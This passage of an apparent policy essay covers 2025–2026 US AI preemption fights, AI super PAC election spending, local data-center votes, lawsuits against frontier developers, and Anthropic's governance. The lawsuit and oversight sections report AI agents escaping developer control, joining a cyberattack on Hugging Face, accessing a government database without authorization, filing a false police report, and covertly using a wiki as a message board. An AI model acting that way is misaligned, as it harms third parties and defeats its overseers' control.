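Supporters tried again that autumn. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a moratorium and might attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Republican and Democratic state officials objected, and this attempt failed too. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that Trump had endorsed it shortly after Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, visited the White House. The administration had already backed a moratorium that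 summer, so the visit might have affected Trump's timing more than his policy.

Trump then acted without Congress, using an executive order on December 11, 2025 to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with those burdensome laws could lose some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

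In 2026, members of both parties proposed federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on June 4 that would have frozen state laws on developing AI models for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Trahan argued that the draft would make the best state rules national and let states keep regulating how people use AI in areas such as hiring and health care, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

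Trahan invited the public to comment by email. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, which vary with a developer's size. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. But the revised bill no longer had an end date for preemption, and ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, objected to the change. ARI also objected that developers would decide whether to release a high-risk model, although the government would have a way to halt it.

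By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as combining preemption, federal power to block unsafe models, and a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

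Congress passed nothing, but supporters of preemption began offering much more in return. In mid-2025, they offered no federal safety rules. Fifteen months later, some were willing to let the government keep a model off the market. They had learned from two defeats that they needed votes from people who wanted regulation. Alarming events also contributed to the change. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason to act.

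### One national standard or many state laws?

The practical case for preemption is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, and 50 sets of rules would cost a lot to follow without making anyone much safer. Small companies would find this hardest. The democratic case is that if developers adapt a model to California's rules and sell that version nationwide, Californians have in effect made rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Even Transformer, which opposed the 2025 preemption attempts, wrote that almost everyone would prefer federal regulation of AI to state regulation.

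Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, argues in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that states should obviously step in if Congress isn't solving the problem. *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) quotes James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, calling preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". A broad ban on state AI laws would also have affected much more than frontier AI. According to Lawfare, 20 states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, which the federal proposal would have blocked without replacing them.

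The complaint that state laws on frontier AI conflict is fairly weak at the moment, because New York amended its law to resemble California's. It would strengthen if other states passed stricter, incompatible rules. The case against federal preemption is strongest when Congress offers nothing in return, but real audits and a power to stop dangerous releases would weaken it.

An end date would matter a lot in either case. If preemption expires after three years and Congress is deadlocked, the states regain their powers. If preemption is permanent, a deadlocked Congress leaves the country with whatever rules it passed first, however much AI has changed since.

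### What AI groups spent on the midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate's 99–1 vote. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not use the money on elections. The condition may have made little difference, because the nonprofit could spend other donors' money on elections instead.

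Many reports put the crypto and AI industries' combined election spending at $250 million, of which White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million to crypto. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Crypto groups spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

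The combined figure also covers groups with different strategies. In the general election, most of the combined money went to competitive races. But Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. AI groups had spent most of their money in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, was running for a Manhattan congressional seat in one of those primaries, and the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Fortune (2026), which also counts other groups, reports $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

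AI groups had less at stake in November. The table is based on White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and excludes crypto money.

| Race | AI money | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from groups linked to Leading the Future; Stan puts it at $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Rogers lost |
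| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same group | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from the same group | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation | Buckhout lost |
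| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary, from another group focused on AI regulation | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans, including one whom Public First had supported, lost eight of these nine races, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A general swing to the Democrats would have produced much the same results even if no voters had considered AI.

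### Did voters care about AI?

Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The groups themselves seldom raised it. Political Bytes (2026) noted that their primary ads were usually about subjects such as immigration and health care. Voters could hardly use those ads to judge a candidate's position on AI.

Data centers were the exception. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to them helped shape key races. The winner in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters across the country rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill without having a view on how developers should test frontier AI, so the results are a much clearer guide for Congress to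 voters' views on data centers than to their views on AI models.

### What wins and losses prove

The win rates that super PACs like to advertise are weak evidence of their influence, because a group can raise its rate by spending small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. Partway through the primaries, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and only one had lost, according to a CNBC story reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

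The crypto network Fairshake shows how much safe races can raise a group's success rate. It claimed a rate of about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. A fair account of AI groups' results would separate competitive races from safe ones and include the amount spent on each.

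Even in competitive races, a group's win-loss record doesn't show how much its spending affected the vote. Groups often spend most where their candidate is at risk of losing, so the money can gain votes even in a race they lose. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without the spending.

The money can also influence politicians who never face an attack. A state legislator considering an AI safety bill now knows that a super PAC spent over $8 million against Bores. If the legislator decides not to write the bill, nobody outside the office will know. Spending on safe seats can gain influence through goodwill, since a sure winner may be more willing to take a call from a donor who helped. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to threaten many candidates in 2028.

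There are signs that the threat has weakened. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White argues that crypto groups got much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which the election results have reduced. The same may be true of AI groups, but the best test will be whether members of the new Congress sponsor bills that the AI industry opposes.

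Voters also can't easily see who is paying for what. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First supports positions that most Americans share, but much of its money comes from a frontier developer and its executives. Because the two largest networks in the debate over AI regulation both depend on AI companies' money, the public has less control over that debate whichever side wins.

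### After the election

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they can't regulate AI alone. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for light regulation that deals with the main concerns. The president can't get Congress to preempt state AI laws without Democratic votes, so those laws will stay unless the two sides make a deal.

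Biometric Update suggests that large technology companies may accept some federal rules in exchange for uniformity and protection from liability, though civil liberties groups will oppose any bill that overrides stronger state laws. Smith thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but doesn't expect one to end the mixture of state laws.

Even without a new law, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents, starting with the administration's unpublished testing framework.

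### How Europe passed a stronger law and then delayed part of it

The European Union has gone further than any US state. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first version barely covered general-purpose models. The elected European Parliament added rules for them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules and won a slimmer version that December. The full Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

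Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice gives the details. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

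Lobbying continued after the Act passed. In 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that businesses needed in order to comply were late. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. In 2026, Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They did not postpone the main duties of frontier developers.

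The delay also shows a risk of preemption. The AI Act largely prevents EU countries from adding their own requirements on the subjects it covers, so people who wanted protection from a biased hiring system in 2026 could not simply turn to their national parliament for stricter rules. If Congress overrides state laws, it could avoid this problem by keeping them in force until the federal rules that replace them apply.

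## Local votes on data centers and lawsuits against AI developers

Many Americans have more say over data centers than over the AI that runs in them. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and chose restriction in 40 of them. Later that month, four nonprofits and California's attorney general filed separate lawsuits in San Francisco over how companies develop AI models.

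### Why a town can refuse a building

Local governments decide what landowners may build, including data centers. Zoning rules divide a town into areas for uses such as homes, farms and industry, so a developer that wants to build one on farmland or residential land usually has to persuade the council to rezone the land. The project may also need building permits, a water connection and tax breaks. An electric utility has to agree to supply it with power, and a state commission often has to approve the contract or any new power lines.

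In many places, residents who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on an ordinance the local council has passed, or propose their own through an initiative. Courts generally allow referendums on legislative decisions, such as changing the zoning map, but not on administrative ones, such as giving a permit to a project that already meets the rules. Opponents of a data center therefore have the most power when its developer needs the rules changed.

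A company with enough computers doesn't need any of these permissions to train a model. It can then sell the model over the internet to people in every town, including towns that refused its data center.

### From petition to veto in Wilmington, Ohio

In early 2026, residents of Wilmington, Ohio, tried to overturn the rezoning of four parcels of land from rural residential to light industrial. A developer wanted the land for a $6 billion data center. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the residents needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529 signatures on March 20.

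In November, voters rejected all four ballot measures to rezone the parcels, so the land stays residential and nobody can legally build a data center there.

This did not ban data centers from Wilmington. The developer could look for land already zoned for industry, or ask for another rezoning and risk another petition. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data center ordinance they considered too weak, and the council repealed it before residents could vote on it. The mayor pointed out that the council could "turn around and re-enact it at the next meeting".

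Many petitions never lead to a vote, and the record of 40 out of 41 excludes the places where this happens. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax breaks. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

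### What voters decided in November

The table sorts the 41 measures, using the list in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
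| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Public vote required on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Permission for particular sites, or terms for negotiating with a developer | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
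| Review requirement for some developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The last row shows the only vote in favor of data centers, in the town of Harwood. The margins elsewhere were generally wide. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of all voters on these measures opposed data center development. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

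Mahoney overstates the measures' legal effect in writing that voters in every place but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned projects. Nine of the 40 restrictive results are advisory, and Maine's moratoriums last only six months. Grove City, Ohio, did not ban projects but will require a public vote on any that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or consume over half a million gallons of water daily. Over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and four of those concerned a single project in Wilmington.

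Voters also favored restrictions in six earlier local votes in 2026. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters chose to require public approval for large tax districts that help finance development. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June on a permanent ban on data centers, which would be California's first according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). Three more votes are due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

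Councils can also act without a public vote. Richmond reported that Snohomish County's emergency moratorium of June 2026 will last at least six months while the council writes permanent rules. By contrast, no known policy has resulted from the county's AI assembly.

### Were people voting on AI?

Voters seem to have been concerned mostly about electricity bills, water and land. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy costs, local control and land use among their concerns. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" canvassers asked about their problems.

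Grove City's limits are set in acres, megawatts and gallons, and none of the measures on Bonatesta's list depends on what the computers will be used for. Data centers also run streaming services and social media, so a ban on large ones affects much more than frontier AI.

Some people surely voted against a data center because they dislike AI, but the results can't show how many. A company could answer most of the stated objections by paying for its own power and using less water, without changing its models.

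In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer continued with the project there, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. The refusal may have saved a lot of water, but it had no obvious effect on AI.

### How much construction can local votes stop?

Ballotpedia describes a proposal in Janesville, Wisconsin, for an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings. In December 2024, the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the country's data centers would need between 74 and 132 gigawatts by 2028. The Janesville campus would account for about 1% of the lower estimate, so opponents would have to stop about nine projects of its size to reduce that estimate by a tenth. Janesville's voters haven't stopped the campus and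 have only required another vote on any project for the site that costs over $450 million.

CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), said the ballot results were "further complicating the tech industry's historic expansion plans". That seems about right, since refusals delay companies and cost them money, but a company can consider many sites at once and needs approval at only some of them. Local votes would matter more if they spread to most of the places with spare electricity.

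When a town rejects a data center, the burden can also shift to people with less power to resist. Mahoney writes that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color. Rejecting a project also doesn't necessarily protect a town from higher electricity bills, since the developer may build elsewhere on the same grid. The state commission that sets electricity rates is a better place to fight over who pays.

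There is a reasonable case for the projects. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers provided up to 31% of a locality's revenue. A typical one employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it opened. In Janesville, the campus would replace a General Motors plant that closed in 2008, so it would not take farmland. If every town can refuse, the country may build fewer data centers than most Americans want, because the benefits are spread widely while the neighbors get the noise.

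States can use that argument to overrule towns. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops cities and counties from applying zoning, noise limits and similar rules to certain data centers. Developers can also sue. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a campus intended for OpenAI and Oracle. At more than a gigawatt, the campus is larger than the one in Janesville. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land, and within weeks the township settled and let the project proceed.

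The federal government has been more cautious about overriding local decisions. In a December 2025 order, President Trump called for a law that would preempt state AI rules but generally leave state laws on data centers alone. The administration has instead offered developers federal land, where local zoning usually doesn't apply.

### Statewide initiatives

A statewide ban would be harder to avoid than a town's. In Ohio, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment against building data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about a thirtieth of the power planned for Janesville. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. The post-election counts include no statewide vote, so the campaign probably fell short. There is also no sign that a statewide measure on AI itself reached a ballot in 2026.

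Voters could use ballot initiatives to regulate AI models as well as to block data centers. About half of the states let residents propose laws by petition, including California, where several frontier developers are based. Californians could use an initiative to ban the release of dangerous models, and unlike SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, it would not need the governor's approval. Its backers would need a lot of money to collect signatures and answer industry advertising, and Congress could still preempt the law.

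### What California wants from OpenAI

A court can order a company to change how it develops AI if the company has broken the law. California has no law specifically against losing control of an AI agent, so both November lawsuits rely on older, broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law lets courts stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights a community shares. Typical examples are polluting a river and blocking a road.

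California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta argues that such testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive.

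The claim of deception may be easier to prove, because the judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants.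 The court order matters more to the public than the penalties, because it could set conditions for testing that no California law now spells out.

OpenAI's main reply so far is that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for rules that cover all of them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was safe.

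The case could also make more information public. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. A settlement could end the case before much of this information became public.

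### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked for something much more drastic. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

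- having AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The companies can hardly dismiss these warnings as uninformed, but an estimate about AI's future in general does not prove that a particular company's next model will cause a disaster.

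The complaint is stronger where it alleges past harm, such as one agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. But a judge who accepted those claims might order better containment and still refuse to halt all development.

Neither November case appears to have produced a ruling. The defendants in the nonprofits' suit had not filed a response by November 13, but some of their defenses are easy to predict.

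They may argue the nonprofits have no right to sue. In 2004, California voters passed an initiative that lets private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this defense may fail. Bonta doesn't face this obstacle, because the law lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf.

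The companies may also argue that nuisance law does not cover products, and courts have disagreed about this. California cities and counties used nuisance law against lead paint makers and settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought legislators should set such policy.

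That concern is serious here too, since California has rejected a ban on releasing dangerous models. If a judge halted frontier development altogether, four nonprofits and a court would have made a bigger decision than the legislature ever did. However, a judge has to hear both sides and give reasons, whereas the White House wrote its testing framework in secret. Californians also elect their attorney general, so they can judge Bonta's lawsuit at the polls.

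### Has a lawsuit changed a developer's plans?

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and he also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September, he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

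After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports the pause and notes that Florida's motion is still pending. No assembly or local vote has been able to influence this kind of decision about frontier AI. But the judge had not ordered anything, and the July attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop. The lawsuit may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision to pause.

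Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. That order would be very hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values. An order to isolate test systems from the internet would be much easier to check.

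Lawsuits can also push companies to develop AI faster. An antitrust lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If the lawsuit succeeds, the companies may be less willing to discuss a pause with each other, even if most of the public wants one.

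## How concentrated AI capability weakens public control

Courts, voters and citizens' assemblies can steer a frontier developer only if they learn what it is doing in time to change it. They also need leverage over the people in charge, such as votes or labor those people depend on. Developers that keep the most capable AI to themselves can weaken both the public's knowledge and its leverage, even if they spend nothing on campaigns.

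### What developers know and the public doesn't

Frontier developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they hold some back altogether. A legislator who tries the best model on sale may therefore be using a weaker model than the developer's own staff.

A few outsiders get a closer look at AI companies' internal models. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI, examine such models and read their written reasoning. The companies kept some control over which non-public evidence METR could use.

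From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to the public because AI that helps build better AI could outpace any rules people write for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

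Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

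Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods responsible would help other companies speed up too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

Even a small difference in wording can mislead people. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it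 omitted how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after publication, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to what it expected from future models, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

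Outsiders may also not learn of a problem until long after it begins. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have waited months to tell anyone after learning that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. No assembly could have discussed this or asked for new rules in the meantime.

### A year to decide, weeks to release

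On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Public processes have been slower. Snohomish County's assembly produced a report a year after the council's vote, California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the governor vetoed the previous bill, and the EU's duties for frontier developers took more than four years.

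Counting releases exaggerates the problem, since several models may be variants of one design. METR's estimate is a better guide. If Anthropic has recently made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, a year-long assembly there would report on technology that had changed as much as it previously did in two years.

The public can deal with some of this by making decisions in advance, as it does with drug regulation. In 1962, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and officials have since applied that standard to individual drugs without a public vote on each one.

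An assembly or legislature could similarly decide, before anyone has built a particular model:

- which dangers a developer must test for, and what happens when a model fails
- who may stop a release, for how long, and who hears the appeal
- how many harmless requests a developer may block to prevent one serious attack
- how soon officials must publish their reasons for restricting a model.

The choices people can make in advance are mostly about values and authority, so they go out of date slowly. People can't decide in advance how to read an ambiguous test result or what to do about an unexpected ability. The export controls on Fable 5 were imposed and lifted within three weeks, too quickly for any assembly to meet. But an earlier assembly could have decided when officials may cut off access to a model and what they must then tell the public. A binding process that restarts whenever a developer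 announces a new model would reach L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

Rules written in advance can fail if they depend on technical details. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a capable model that needed less compute falls outside the definition. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

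Governments can also make developers wait, so how much time the public gets is partly a political choice. Neither the 30 days of early access in the June executive order nor the 90 days in the draft would be long enough for a whole assembly, but members who had already studied the subject could reconvene within 90 days.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, and the board can fire the chief executive. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but it gave most of this power to two small groups. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

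| Group | Power at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, with four trustees and one vacancy | Elects and can remove four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors and decides shareholder proposals |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including public investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
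| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| Employees | A vote on certain limited matters |

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to delay a model and the founders didn't, the trustees couldn't order a delay, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they could choose four directors who favor delay, and those four could outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1% doesn't cover the trust's seats. However, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

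Anthropic warned public investors that they generally won't be able to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They get real influence only if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share then votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. That share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which will make it slow to replace.

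The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the leaders of a health charity and a national security think tank. They hold no financial stake and may well make better decisions than investors would. But the existing trustees choose new ones, and the public cannot nominate or remove trustees.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects as well as those of shareholders. This duty helps the public less than it seems to because, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue to enforce it. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who loses a job or a home because of Anthropic's AI could not bring that claim unless they held enough shares.

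The share sale made the structure easier to understand. On October 7, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, complained that the trust agreement was not public and worked out by elimination who had appointed one of the directors. Less than three weeks later, securities law required Anthropic to explain its governance to investors, which gave the public a clearer account of who controls a frontier developer than any AI law had.

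### What the public kept at OpenAI

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the public had a way to influence it that it lacks with Anthropic. State attorneys general oversee charities' assets, and in California and Delaware voters elect them. In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A coalition of nonprofits urged California to intervene, as one of its leaders recalls in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general.

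This is one of the better examples of outside pressure changing a frontier developer's decision. The coalition wasn't solely responsible, since Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion. But without elected officials who could block the plan, OpenAI would have had much less reason to listen to either.

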